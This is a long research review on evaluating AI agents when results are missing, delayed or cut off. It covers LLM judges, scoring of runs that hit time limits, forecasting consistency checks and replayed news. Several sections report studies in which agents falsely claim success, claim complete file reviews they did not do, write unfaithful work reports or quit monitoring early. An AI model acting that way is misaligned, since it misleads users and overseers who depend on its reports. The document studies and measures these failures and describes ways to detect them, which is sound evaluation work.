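The experiment was a pilot, and its report is a draft. It covered one agent, one open-ended task and one simulated population. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses beforehand but had not finished the procedure for freezing them, and they modified the apparatus along the way. They also widened the definition of a false success after registering a narrower one, which counted only accepted changes with exactly no effect. Under the narrower definition, all three arrangements would have scored zero, because every unhelpful change accepted on the signup task did harm. The wider definition includes harmful changes, which is clearly more sensible. The researchers plan a larger study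 with several agents and other formulas.

### Better information or a better judge

Other researchers have tested parts of the conclusion on different tasks. The most direct support comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), in which three models checked 1,100 factual claims with and without the documents that the claims came from. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Every model was more accurate with the documents (77.5% to 79.5%, averaged over true and false claims) than any model was without them (56.5% to 58.7%).

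They also sent the judges' criticisms back to a model so that it could revise its work. A loop like this can do worse with a poorly informed judge than with none. On a test of following detailed instructions, the model's first attempt met 84% of the requirements. After one round of criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions, it met 70%. When it was told to revise without any criticism, it met 87%. In a smaller test over three rounds, the uninformed judge made the work worse each time.

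In the same experiments, how much a judge with the relevant information helped depended heavily on which model was judging. In a test of question answering, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of correct answers by 1 percentage point when it could see the relevant facts, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 16. On arithmetic, criticism from the informed Gemini judge made the answers slightly worse, while criticism from the informed Claude judge improved them.

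The choice of model can also matter when nobody has measured the result yet. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models whether proposed changes to machine-learning programs would help. Given the same information, the best model correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the changes, and the weakest for 69%. Similarly, of the judges that Yan and colleagues tried on software tests, only the largest detectably improved the forecast. A capable model can reason about how a training method will behave, perhaps much better than it can predict how visitors will respond to a testimonial.

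Records may also contain evidence that judges fail to use. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether five models could tell real successes from false claims of completion in customer-service transcripts. None reached an AUC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple word-frequency classifier, trained on runs with known outcomes, reached 0.83 on new tasks without access to the customer database when making predictions. It did better because it had learned from earlier outcomes that confident closing language is a poor sign of success.

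Past results can help an LLM judge in the same way. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied loops in which an agent repeatedly modifies a machine-learning program. Before anyone ran the changes, a judge compared pairs of proposals and predicted which would help more. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and an answer counted only if it was the same both times. Early in a loop, 82.8% of these answers were correct. After three or more successful changes, 56.9% were, although the judge answered consistently more often than before. The signup runs similarly began with large, obvious gains, followed by doubtful refinements.

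Ji and Ding then showed the judge a few similar changes from earlier in the same loop and whether each had worked. Its accuracy late in the loop rose to 83.5%. The judge in the signup experiment saw its own past verdicts but never the signups that followed, so it had no way to learn that added text was driving visitors away. Giving it those results would be a fairer test of whether an evaluator must measure every change.

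Correcting a model's predictions with past results reduces the error but does not remove it. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses real tests of headlines from the website Upworthy to check a model's predictions of how much phrasing a headline as a question changes the share of people who click. The model's estimate missed the measured effect by 0.072 percentage points. After the researchers corrected the predictions using other tests from the same collection, the best version missed by 0.037 points.

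As a middle option between reading the record and measuring the final outcome, an evaluator can inspect the agent's work directly. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends this because files, database entries and live web pages may not match the agent's account of them. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on office workflows and banking requests. Its evaluator opened files and checked the software's state, then used the results to choose between attempts and to revise the agent's instructions.

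| Method | Office workflows passed | Banking requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Loop without active inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Loop with active inspection | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| Loop guided by the true score | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Inspection added about three percentage points on each task, and using the true score added several more. The second gap is approximate because the loop guided by the true score also used a different search method. These tasks suit inspection well because success depends on the state of software that the evaluator can open. At the hospital, an evaluator could open the new forms and check that every clinic had received them, but this wouldn't show how insurers will respond. The hospital already has old forms matched with the decisions they received, which would be more useful.

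## How runs end and what the ending shows

An evaluator who can neither measure the outcome nor inspect the agent's work may still know how the run ended. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen and colleagues tested how well the ending matches what happened. They gave 20 models 1,000 short tasks as embodied agents moving around simulated houses. The tasks included turning on a lamp, finding an object that was out of view, and checking whether an appliance was on. The agent received no signal that an action had worked, and it had to end the run by reporting a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed".

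A program that knew the true state of the house then gave each run two scores. World completion is 1 if the goal holds when the run ends. Benchmark success is 1 only if the goal holds and the agent has filed a report that matches. Three labels describe endings that went wrong:

- **False report.** The agent filed a report that the state of the house contradicts.
- **No report.** The agent used up its steps without filing one.
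- **Invalid-action limit.** The agent issued too many malformed commands, so the program stopped the run.

ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of runs, and the open model InternVL3.5-38B did so in 39.9%, but their benchmark success rates were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL ended 661 runs without a report. In 201 of those, it had already reached the goal but carried on, mostly walking around, until it ran out of steps. Treating "no report" as failure to reach the goal would therefore misjudge 30% of the 661 runs.

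InternVL scored lower than Doubao but made fewer false claims. Doubao filed a false report in 37.2% of its runs, while InternVL did so in at most 16.5%, since its other runs ended in success or without a report. A user who can easily check whether a lamp is on might prefer Doubao for its higher score, but one who has to rely on the report might prefer InternVL because it tends to end failed runs without a report.

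The gap between the two scores doesn't measure reliability either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached the goal in 25.2% of runs and achieved benchmark success in 21.1%, a gap of only 4.1 points, but it filed a false report in 69.9% of runs. The gap was small because the model seldom reached the goal, so it had few successes to leave unreported. When the task was only to look at an object and report which of two states it was in, the model earned credit in 45.6% of runs.

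For the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed anything relevant. The models may have misread their observations, or they may have reported success to end a task they could not do. The second explanation would still be a failure of reporting, because the models could have reported "fail" instead.

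Some models still reported badly when the task became easier. In a further experiment, the program told agents after each action whether they had been too far from an object or had walked into an obstacle. The share of runs in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal then rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its benchmark success rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but its benchmark success rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often ended with no report. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and a simulated house is an unusual setting for an agent's work, but the result shows that doing a task and recognising that it is done can improve separately.

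### What a claim of success is worth

Newer models also make false claims. In *CodeActionBench*, the robot-control test, a hidden program checks the physical result. The table compares the program's finding with the agent's closing verdict for three configurations, each with 75 attempts.

| Model and harness | Failed attempts that the agent called a success | Failed attempts with no verdict | Claims of success that were true |
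|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 3 | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 18 | 30 of 41 (73%) |

Opus had a lower rate of false success claims in Claude Code than in the benchmark's own harness because it more often hit a limit there before it could give a verdict. Among failed attempts in which it did give a verdict, it claimed success in 13 of 27 with one harness and 11 of 23 with the other, or 48% both times. A harness that cuts off more runs can therefore lower the rate of false claims without making the agent any better at judging its work.

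The last column needs to be compared with each configuration's overall success rate. With the reference harness, Opus succeeded in 49% of all its attempts and in 73% of those where it claimed success. For Astra, the figures were 73% and 95%. These claims are informative, unlike those of the agent in the signup experiment, which claimed an improvement in every cycle. But an evaluator who accepted Opus's claims of success would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

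Evaluators can catch some false claims without knowing the outcome. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. The paper's test, OverclaimBench, asks agents to review sets of files, for example to look for security flaws in a billing service or to check a collection of mathematical proofs, and to explain what their review covered. The files all fit within the text each model can process at once, so an agent that skips one has not run out of room.

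The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). An LLM judge with access to the list of opened files classified what the agents had told the user. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap.

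Models misled people in different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but did not mention the gap in 65.9%. Counting only explicit false claims would make Grok look more honest, even though it gave users the wrong impression more often.

Complete reviews were so rare that an agent's claim to have done one was weak evidence that it had. Even if the agent had claimed completeness in all 366 complete runs, only 47% of the 775 claims would have been true. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. Any agent that reads less would be expected to miss more, so the comparison does not show that false claimants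 work worse than agents that admit a gap. An admission does, however, give the owner of the billing service a reason to look again.

The same problem appears in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, drew reports at random from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. In one conversation, the agent said a change to a program would ensure that its database tables existed. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

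The 37.2% includes any report with even one unsupported detail, and a long report contains many claims, so the figure is not the rate at which agents falsely say they have finished. In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, 69.3% overstated success. However, the researchers found these claims by looking for cases where a user objected and the agent backed down, and users probably notice a broken program more often than a wrong technical explanation. Resolving such a case took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time.

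The same study built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the preceding record. It scored 93.1% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was just asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector did far better than the judges in Advani's study, which struggled to tell real successes from false ones, but deciding whether the record supports a claim is easier than deciding whether the task succeeded, as Advani's judges had to do.

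Another remedy is to stop the agent from setting its own label. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, observe that in the most common agent frameworks a step ends when the agent says it has finished. In their system, a step counts as done only after it passes a separate check that the agent cannot edit, so the label is only as reliable as the check. They tested their checks by damaging finished work. After they repaired the checks, none of 209 damaged versions passed, but 23.3% passed when they tried new kinds of damage. One check meant to catch invented legal citations recognised only citations to law reports on its list, so an invented case from an invented law report passed.

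### Time-outs and early exits

A time-out shows that the agent was still working, but not how close it was to finishing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the long computing tasks described earlier, gave 17 models up to 90 minutes for each of 46 tasks. A program again scored the work from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.95 counted as a solution. Of the 660 unsolved runs that the researchers classified, 518 ran out of time, 124 ended because the agent stopped, and 18 ended with a fault in the harness.

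Most agents that ran out of time were far from finishing. Their average score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Counting these runs as failures is therefore less misleading than if they had been nearly complete, but it is still not quite right, because some agents found solutions late under the longer limit in the second version of the benchmark.

Li and colleagues say that early exits often indicate overconfidence. In 14 of the 124 early exits, the agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75, apparently believing it had finished. The researchers call these false finishes. Seven of them occurred on the same task, each with a different model, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Since seven models stopped at nearly the same point, the most likely cause is a requirement that was hard to see from the instructions.

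The other 110 early exits are harder to interpret. Those of the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 0.11 on average, and those of its successor, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 0.51. Some of these agents may have thought they were done, while others may have given up and said so. Both cases are labeled "early exit", so an evaluator who wants to measure overconfidence also needs the agent's closing message.

### Tasks in which the event never happens

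For some tasks, an agent should keep running until the time limit rather than stop early. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, tested agents on jobs that consist mostly of waiting, such as watching a music site and liking the first song whose lyrics mention a subway. The benchmark has 100 such tasks on ten simulated websites, where emails arrive and prices move on a fixed schedule whatever the agent does. The agent opens a contact page when it believes the job is complete.

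An agent that knew the simulation lasted ten minutes could cheat by declaring success just before the end. The researchers therefore included 20 tasks in which the event never happens. The agent passes such a task only if it is still monitoring when time runs out.

They tested three models, each with two ways of waiting. Five of the six combinations passed 95% to 100% of the 20 tasks. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a "sleep" command, which pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. It passed 70%, because it sometimes stopped watching when the user had asked it to continue. It then told the user, for example, that it had checked the chats and found no mention from the person in question. That message was true, so a test for false claims would not have caught the failure.

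GPT-5.4 almost always kept watching when it had a tool that checks the page every second and calls the model only if something has changed. The median cost of a task was also lower with this tool, at $0.23 instead of $1.17. GPT-5.4's quitting was therefore partly due to its harness, as were Opus's missing verdicts in the robot tasks.

A good result on these 20 tasks proves little by itself, since an agent that does nothing would pass every one. It has to be combined with results on the other 80, where the event happens and an idle agent fails. With GPT-5.4 and the better waiting tool, the overall pass rate was 75%.

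The designers of a simulation know that the event will never come, but in a real run the evaluator learns much less from a period without the event. If an agent watches for concert tickets until midnight and none go on sale, the evaluator knows only that the agent raised no false alarm before midnight. The outcome is censored because the run ended before anyone could see whether the agent would have noticed tickets going on sale the next morning.

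### Counting runs that a limit cut off

Before deciding how to count an unfinished run, an evaluator has to know what ended it. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, sort endings into three categories. They ran Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on several benchmarks, including 500 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop:

- **Completed (163 runs).** The benchmark returned a verdict of success or failure.
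- **Step budget (145 runs).** The run reached a limit of 30 steps, which the researchers had fixed in advance.
- **Parser failure (192 runs).** The agent's output was so malformed that the harness could not carry it out.

The researchers treat only the runs that reached the step budget as censored, because that limit is set from outside and applies to every run. Parser failures come from the agent, and an agent that cannot write a valid command is probably also struggling with the task. The researchers leave out the 192 runs that ended this way when they score the agent's forecasts. A company that wanted to know how often the agent buys the right product should count them as failures, because the customer gets nothing.

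Suppose an evaluator has 100 runs, of which 40 succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were cut off at a fixed limit. If the cut-off runs count as failures, the success rate is 40%. If the evaluator drops them, it is 40 out of 70, or 57%. Any number of the 30 might have succeeded if they had continued, so the true rate lies between 40% and 70%. A larger sample with the same proportions would not narrow this range.

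For a customer who needs the work within the limit, 40% is the right figure. If the limit was only meant to save money and the evaluator wants to know how often the agent would eventually succeed, the answer is uncertain. Dropping the cut-off runs gives the right rate only if they would have succeeded as often as the others. This is doubtful, because a limit cuts off the slow runs. On WebShop, the cut-off runs had used 30 steps, while completed runs averaged 9.9, which suggests that the cut-off runs had harder tasks.

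The direct way to find out how cut-off runs would have ended is to let some of them continue. Raghu and colleagues did this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Of 2,000 runs, 1,529 finished, 458 reached the limit of seven steps per question, and 13 ended in parser failures. They took 100 of the runs that had reached the limit and resumed each one up to ten times from where it had stopped. They kept the 87 that had at least five usable continuations.

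The average chance of success for cut-off runs was 0.24, but few runs were close to that average. In 68% of them, no continuation succeeded, while in 23%, more than half did. The label did not show which of these groups a run belonged to.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the success rate for the whole benchmark, leaving out the parser failures. The completed runs had a success rate of 58%. Counting the cut-off runs as failures lowers the rate to 45%, and counting them all as successes raises it to 68%. If the 458 cut-off runs had an average chance of success of 24%, the eventual rate would be about 50%, with a range of 48% to 52% from the sampling error in that average. Resuming 100 runs therefore narrowed the range from 23 points to about 4, though the 13 runs the researchers excluded might shift it slightly.

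### Scoring forecasts when the result is missing

An agent can also state its probability of success at every step, so the evaluator has a forecast even if a limit ends the run. These forecasts need checking because they can be too high. In customer-service tasks, Gemma mostly gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00 but succeeded in only 44% of the 201 completed runs. When Raghu and colleagues corrected the forecasts using results from other runs, these three values became 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47.

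The researchers mainly use the log score, which is the cross-entropy penalty with its sign reversed, so higher is better. If the agent forecasts a probability F of success, it scores ln F when the run succeeds and ln(1 − F) when it fails. A forecast of 0.8 scores −0.223 for a success and −1.609 for a failure. The log score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

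The score for a whole run is a weighted average over its steps. Early forecasts get more weight because they can affect everything the agent does afterwards. In a run of three steps, the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

A cut-off run has no result to put into the formula. The exact score uses q instead, the probability that the run would have succeeded if it had continued from the point where it stopped. Each forecast then scores

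q × ln F + (1 − q) × ln(1 − F)

This is the average score the forecast would have earned over many continuations of the run. It is also fair to earlier forecasts. If a run has a 0.6 chance of success at step 3, later events will raise or lower that chance, but the changes average out over many such runs, so a forecaster who says 0.6 at step 3 still gets the best average score.

The method makes two assumptions. The first is that, for a given task, when the limit falls is independent of when the run would have been decided. A limit of 30 steps for every run meets this condition. The second is that, given the record up to the stopping point, the fact that the run was stopped adds no information about whether it would have succeeded. Even when both assumptions hold, cut-off runs can differ from completed ones, so dropping the cut-off runs can give the wrong success rate.

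Estimating q by resuming runs costs money, and some environments cannot be restored to an earlier state. An evaluator can instead train a model to predict q from runs with known results. The cheapest option is to set q to zero and score every cut-off run as a failure, so each forecast gets a score of ln(1 − F). The table shows the effect on a run whose true chance of success was 0.5.

| Forecast | Exact score | Shortcut |
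|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.204 | −0.105 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.9 | −1.204 | −2.303 |

The truthful forecast of 0.5 does best under the exact score. But with the shortcut, a forecast of 0.1 scores −0.105, which beats the truthful one, and 0.01 would do better still. An agent trained on the shortcut score would learn to forecast too low on any run that might reach the limit.

Raghu and colleagues prove that the shortcut rewards a truthful forecast of the chance that a run will both finish within the limit and succeed, rather than the chance that it would eventually succeed. In the example with 100 runs, suppose the 30 cut-off runs had an average chance of 0.5 of eventually succeeding. Then 55 runs would eventually succeed, and a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual runs should say 0.55, but the shortcut gives the best score for saying 0.40. That forecast is sensible for a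 customer with a deadline but wrong for anyone who wants to know whether more time would help.

The direction of the error depends on whether the forecasts are high or low. In the resumed HotpotQA runs, the corrected forecasts were mostly low and got a better score with the shortcut than with the measured chances (−0.469 compared with −0.574). The agent's uncorrected forecasts were high and got a worse score with the shortcut (−1.925 compared with −1.287). Comparing a cautious agent with a confident one on the shortcut score would therefore give the cautious agent an unearned advantage.

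In WebShop, this shortcut made the forecasts look more accurate without any new evidence that they were. The corrected forecasts scored −0.816 on the 163 completed runs. The researchers then added the 145 cut-off runs, whose eventual outcomes were unknown, and counted them all as failures. The average rose to −0.657 because the forecast chances of success were already fairly low.

### Why stopping runs that look bad breaks the assumptions

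If the hospital group ends every run on day thirty, it has a fixed limit, but the assumptions no longer hold if a manager ends a run on day twelve because it seems to be going badly. They also fail if an automatic monitor, such as the one in *StopLoss*, ends a run for that reason.

Suppose 100 runs are each halfway done, and 50 look promising and 50 look bad. If all of them finished, 80% of the promising runs and 20% of the bad-looking ones would succeed, so the true success rate is 50%. Now suppose a power cut ends half the runs in each group. Of the 50 that remain, 20 promising runs and 5 bad-looking runs succeed, which gives the correct rate of 50%.

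If a monitor stops the 50 bad-looking runs out of 100, and 40 of the remaining 50 succeed, the success rate is 80% if the stopped runs are dropped and 40% if they are counted as failures. The first figure is especially tempting to report because it rises as the monitor becomes stricter, so a team could raise its reported success rate from 50% to 80% without improving any run.

The monitor violates the first assumption because the time at which it stops a run depends on how the run is going. For example, an agent stuck in a loop would take a long time to reach any result, and monitors also tend to stop such agents early.

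The second assumption holds if the monitor uses only the trajectory, because an evaluator with the same trajectory then learns nothing more from the decision to stop. It can fail if the monitor uses other information. Suppose the hospital's manager stops the run after an insurer calls to complain about the new forms. The call isn't in the trajectory, so the decision to stop is evidence that the forms would have failed, and an estimate of q based on the trajectory alone would be too high.

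Even a monitor that uses only the trajectory makes q hard to estimate. A model that predicts q has to learn from runs with known results, and if the monitor stops every bad-looking run, none of those runs gets a result. The evaluator would then have to extrapolate from promising runs to bad-looking ones. Resuming the stopped runs would solve this, but would spend the money the monitor was supposed to save.

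Raghu and colleagues leave this case to other statistical methods, including one that gives extra weight to the runs that were not stopped. That method works if the monitor lets some bad-looking runs continue at random. If it lets one in five continue, 10 of the 50 reach their natural end, and on average 2 of those succeed. Each of the 10 counts as five runs, so the evaluator counts the 2 successes as 10 among the 50 bad-looking runs. Adding the 40 successes among the promising runs gives 50 out of 100, which is correct.

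Sparing these runs gives up a fifth of the monitor's savings and leaves a noisier estimate. One extra success among the 10 spared runs would move the estimated success rate by five points, so a team with few runs would need to spare more of them. The team also has to choose them at random before anyone looks at them closely. If an engineer spares the runs that seem most likely to recover, the weighted estimate will overstate how often the stopped runs would have succeeded.

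## Forecasts scored before the event is known

Public events such as elections take place whatever anyone does to the forecaster, whereas stopping an agent's run can hide its result for good. An evaluator can therefore score a forecast today with a proxy, wait for the event, and then check whether the proxy picked out the better forecasters. To avoid the wait, researchers have tested whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other, and have asked about past events that the forecaster has not heard of.

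### Probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite. Treat each probability as the price the forecaster would pay for a ticket worth 1 if that outcome occurs. A bettor sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.1. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.1. The evaluator can calculate this sure gain without knowing the outcome.

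In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used ten checks to test whether forecasters that contradict themselves less are also more accurate. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another covers conditional probabilities. If a forecaster gives a politician a 0.5 chance of being nominated and a 0.6 chance of winning once nominated, it must give a 0.3 chance (0.5 × 0.6) of both happening.

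The researchers took 242 questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and all had known answers by late August 2024. They combined the questions into logically linked sets and put each question to each forecaster separately. The forecasters used eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

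To measure the size of a contradiction, the researchers calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning in a simulated market whose prices move as the bettor trades. For an event with forecast *p* and its opposite with forecast *q*, the gain is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For 0.6 and 0.5, the gain is about 0.01, less than the 0.1 above because the prices move against the bettor. For 0.89 and 0.01, it is about 0.057. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the same error produces a larger gain when a probability is close to 0 or 1. The researchers counted a gain of 0.01 or more as a failed check. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the checks on opposites from the platforms.

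The table shows how strongly the size of forecasters' contradictions correlated with their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means the forecasters with the largest contradictions were the least accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything would pass.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions | Does always answering 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, as in the nomination example | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
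| A chain of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| "P or Q" equals P plus "Q without P" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| "P and Q" is no likelier than either | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| "P or Q" is no less likely than either | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The check on opposites was no use on news questions, where forecasters that did better on it tended to be slightly less accurate. The combined result is also less impressive than it looks, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below 0.62 and 0.49. The two checks on conditions predicted accuracy clearly better than the exam did on both sets of questions, although there were few forecasters.

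A forecaster that always answers 0.5 uses no information about the question, and its Brier score is always 0.25. Yet it would pass seven of the ten checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. It fails the nomination example because it answers 0.5 where the answer should be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The three checks it fails had the three highest correlations on the news questions, so one way to choose a check is to see whether this forecaster fails it.

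More consistency checks make it harder for a forecaster to pass by accident, but no number of them can guarantee that the forecaster knows anything. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities never contradict each other, so before the market opens, a bettor can't be sure of profiting from them.

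Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions about events up to 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them. Until the answers are known, using these checks to compare forecasters means assuming that a link found over a few months in 2024 also holds over several years.

### Consistency in later models

Newer models do well on simple checks, and a check that nearly every model passes can't show which model is best. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested scored very well on two simple checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other.

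Andrews and Sarkar used a more demanding test on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, which they divided into four ranges. The ranges can be combined into 14 events, and the researchers asked about each in a separate session. They then calculated the largest guaranteed gain from betting on any mixture of the 14 events at the model's probabilities. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. The combined probability exceeds their sum by 0.0334, so a bettor could make a guaranteed gain of 0.011 for each unit staked across the three bets.

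Over 100 combinations of stock and date, the average sure gain ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models ranked in nearly the same order on sure gain as on the Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The sure gain distinguished 101 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, while the Brier score distinguished only 32. This is the best evidence so far that consistency can stand in for accuracy, but it covers only next-day stock returns, and those returns may have been in some models' training data.

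The measure also depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions at once, and grew when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Two models that know the same amount about stocks may therefore get different scores because of how they were asked.

Removing contradictions does not reliably improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, but the forecasts did not become reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Two of the paper's methods removed every contradiction it measured, so an evaluator with only the consistency scores would have rated them equally. Moving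 the forecasts to the nearest consistent values improved the Brier score by 2.8%, but asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts made it 4.0% worse.

The best results came from a small model that Yuan and colleagues trained on past questions with known answers. It left some contradictions in place but improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When the model didn't have access to the forecaster's written reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also describes earlier research in which training a model on the results of its forecasts reduced its contradictions. Training on known results therefore seems to improve consistency more dependably than removing contradictions improves accuracy.

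### Replaying the past

An evaluator can measure accuracy itself, without waiting, by asking about events that have already happened. If the events took place after the model's training data ends, their results are sealed outcomes. The main danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. For example, a search tool might return a later article or an old web page that someone has since updated.

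*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news of January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents forecast the answers to 330 questions based on Al Jazeera articles and could revise their forecasts each day. They could search millions of news articles, but only those published by the simulated date. To prevent leaks, the researchers blocked web access and used copies of articles saved at the time. They avoided commercial search services after finding problems with their date filters.

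An agent could name up to five possible answers to each question and give each answer a probability. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. An agent that gives 0.6 to the right answer and 0.3 to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.75. One that gives 0.2 to the right answer and 0.7 to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.8² + 0.7²), or −0.13. An agent that makes no prediction scores 0.

GPT-5.5 did best, but its favoured answer was right for only 25% of the questions. The open models scored below 0 in their recommended harnesses, which is worse than giving no forecast. GPT-5.5 was also often overconfident, giving a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.5 in 27% of its wrong final forecasts.

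Because a replay can be repeated, the researchers could change one thing at a time. When GPT-5.5 received no new articles during the simulation, its accuracy fell to 18%. When it answered each question on the day before the result, with no earlier forecast to revise, its accuracy rose to 31%. Agents appear to keep old forecasts too long. In another experiment, all five models started from the forecasts of the weakest agent, and none had raised its score back to 0 by the end.

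Replays of this kind suit forecasting because a forecast rarely changes the event. The hospital could replay last year's insurance decisions to test an agent that predicts refusals, but not one that rewrites the forms, because nobody knows how the insurers would have responded to the new forms.

### A pilot with 21 companies

A replay that uses only events from after the training data ends is limited to recent months. To study outcomes that take longer, such as whether a new company succeeds, an evaluator needs older cases, which the model may have read about.

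Manchuliantsau piloted RouteCast, a system in which language models extract information about a company's plans and a fixed program turns it into a score. The pilot covered 26 companies that had taken part in the start-up programme Y Combinator between 2012 and 2014. Manchuliantsau reconstructed descriptions of the companies as they were then, and fixed the scores before comparing them with what had happened. Five companies had mixed results and were left out of the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank successes above failures. That left six successes and 15 failures.

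| Scorer | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RouteCast | 0.756 | 0.471 to 0.980 |
| Simple fixed rule | 0.700 | 0.406 to 0.948 |
| LLM judge, names hidden | 0.678 | 0.419 to 0.897 |
| LLM judge, names shown | 0.761 | 0.515 to 0.944 |

RouteCast correctly ranked 68 of the 90 possible pairs of one success and one failure, drawn from six successes and 15 failures. The interval for its AUC includes 0.5, so the result is compatible with guessing as well as with near-perfect ranking. One successful company, a local delivery service, scored higher than only three of the 15 failures. Without it, RouteCast's AUC would have been 0.867 instead of 0.756.

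The LLM judge did better when it was given the companies' names. Leaked knowledge would produce this pattern, because the judge's training data probably included articles about what became of these companies, and a name makes those articles easier to recall. But the improvement is only seven or eight of the 90 pairs, and the two intervals overlap almost completely, so it could easily be chance. A name might also help the judge recall facts that were already public in 2014, which a forecaster at the time could fairly have used.

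Hiding the names does not ensure that the judge is ignorant either, since a distinctive product can identify a company. The pilot's case table marks four of the six successes and two of the 15 failures as recognisable. A score based only on that mark would have an AUC of 0.767, higher than that of any of the four scorers, so recognition alone could explain results as good as these. There is some evidence against that explanation, because two of the four recognisable companies to which RouteCast gave its highest scores had failed.

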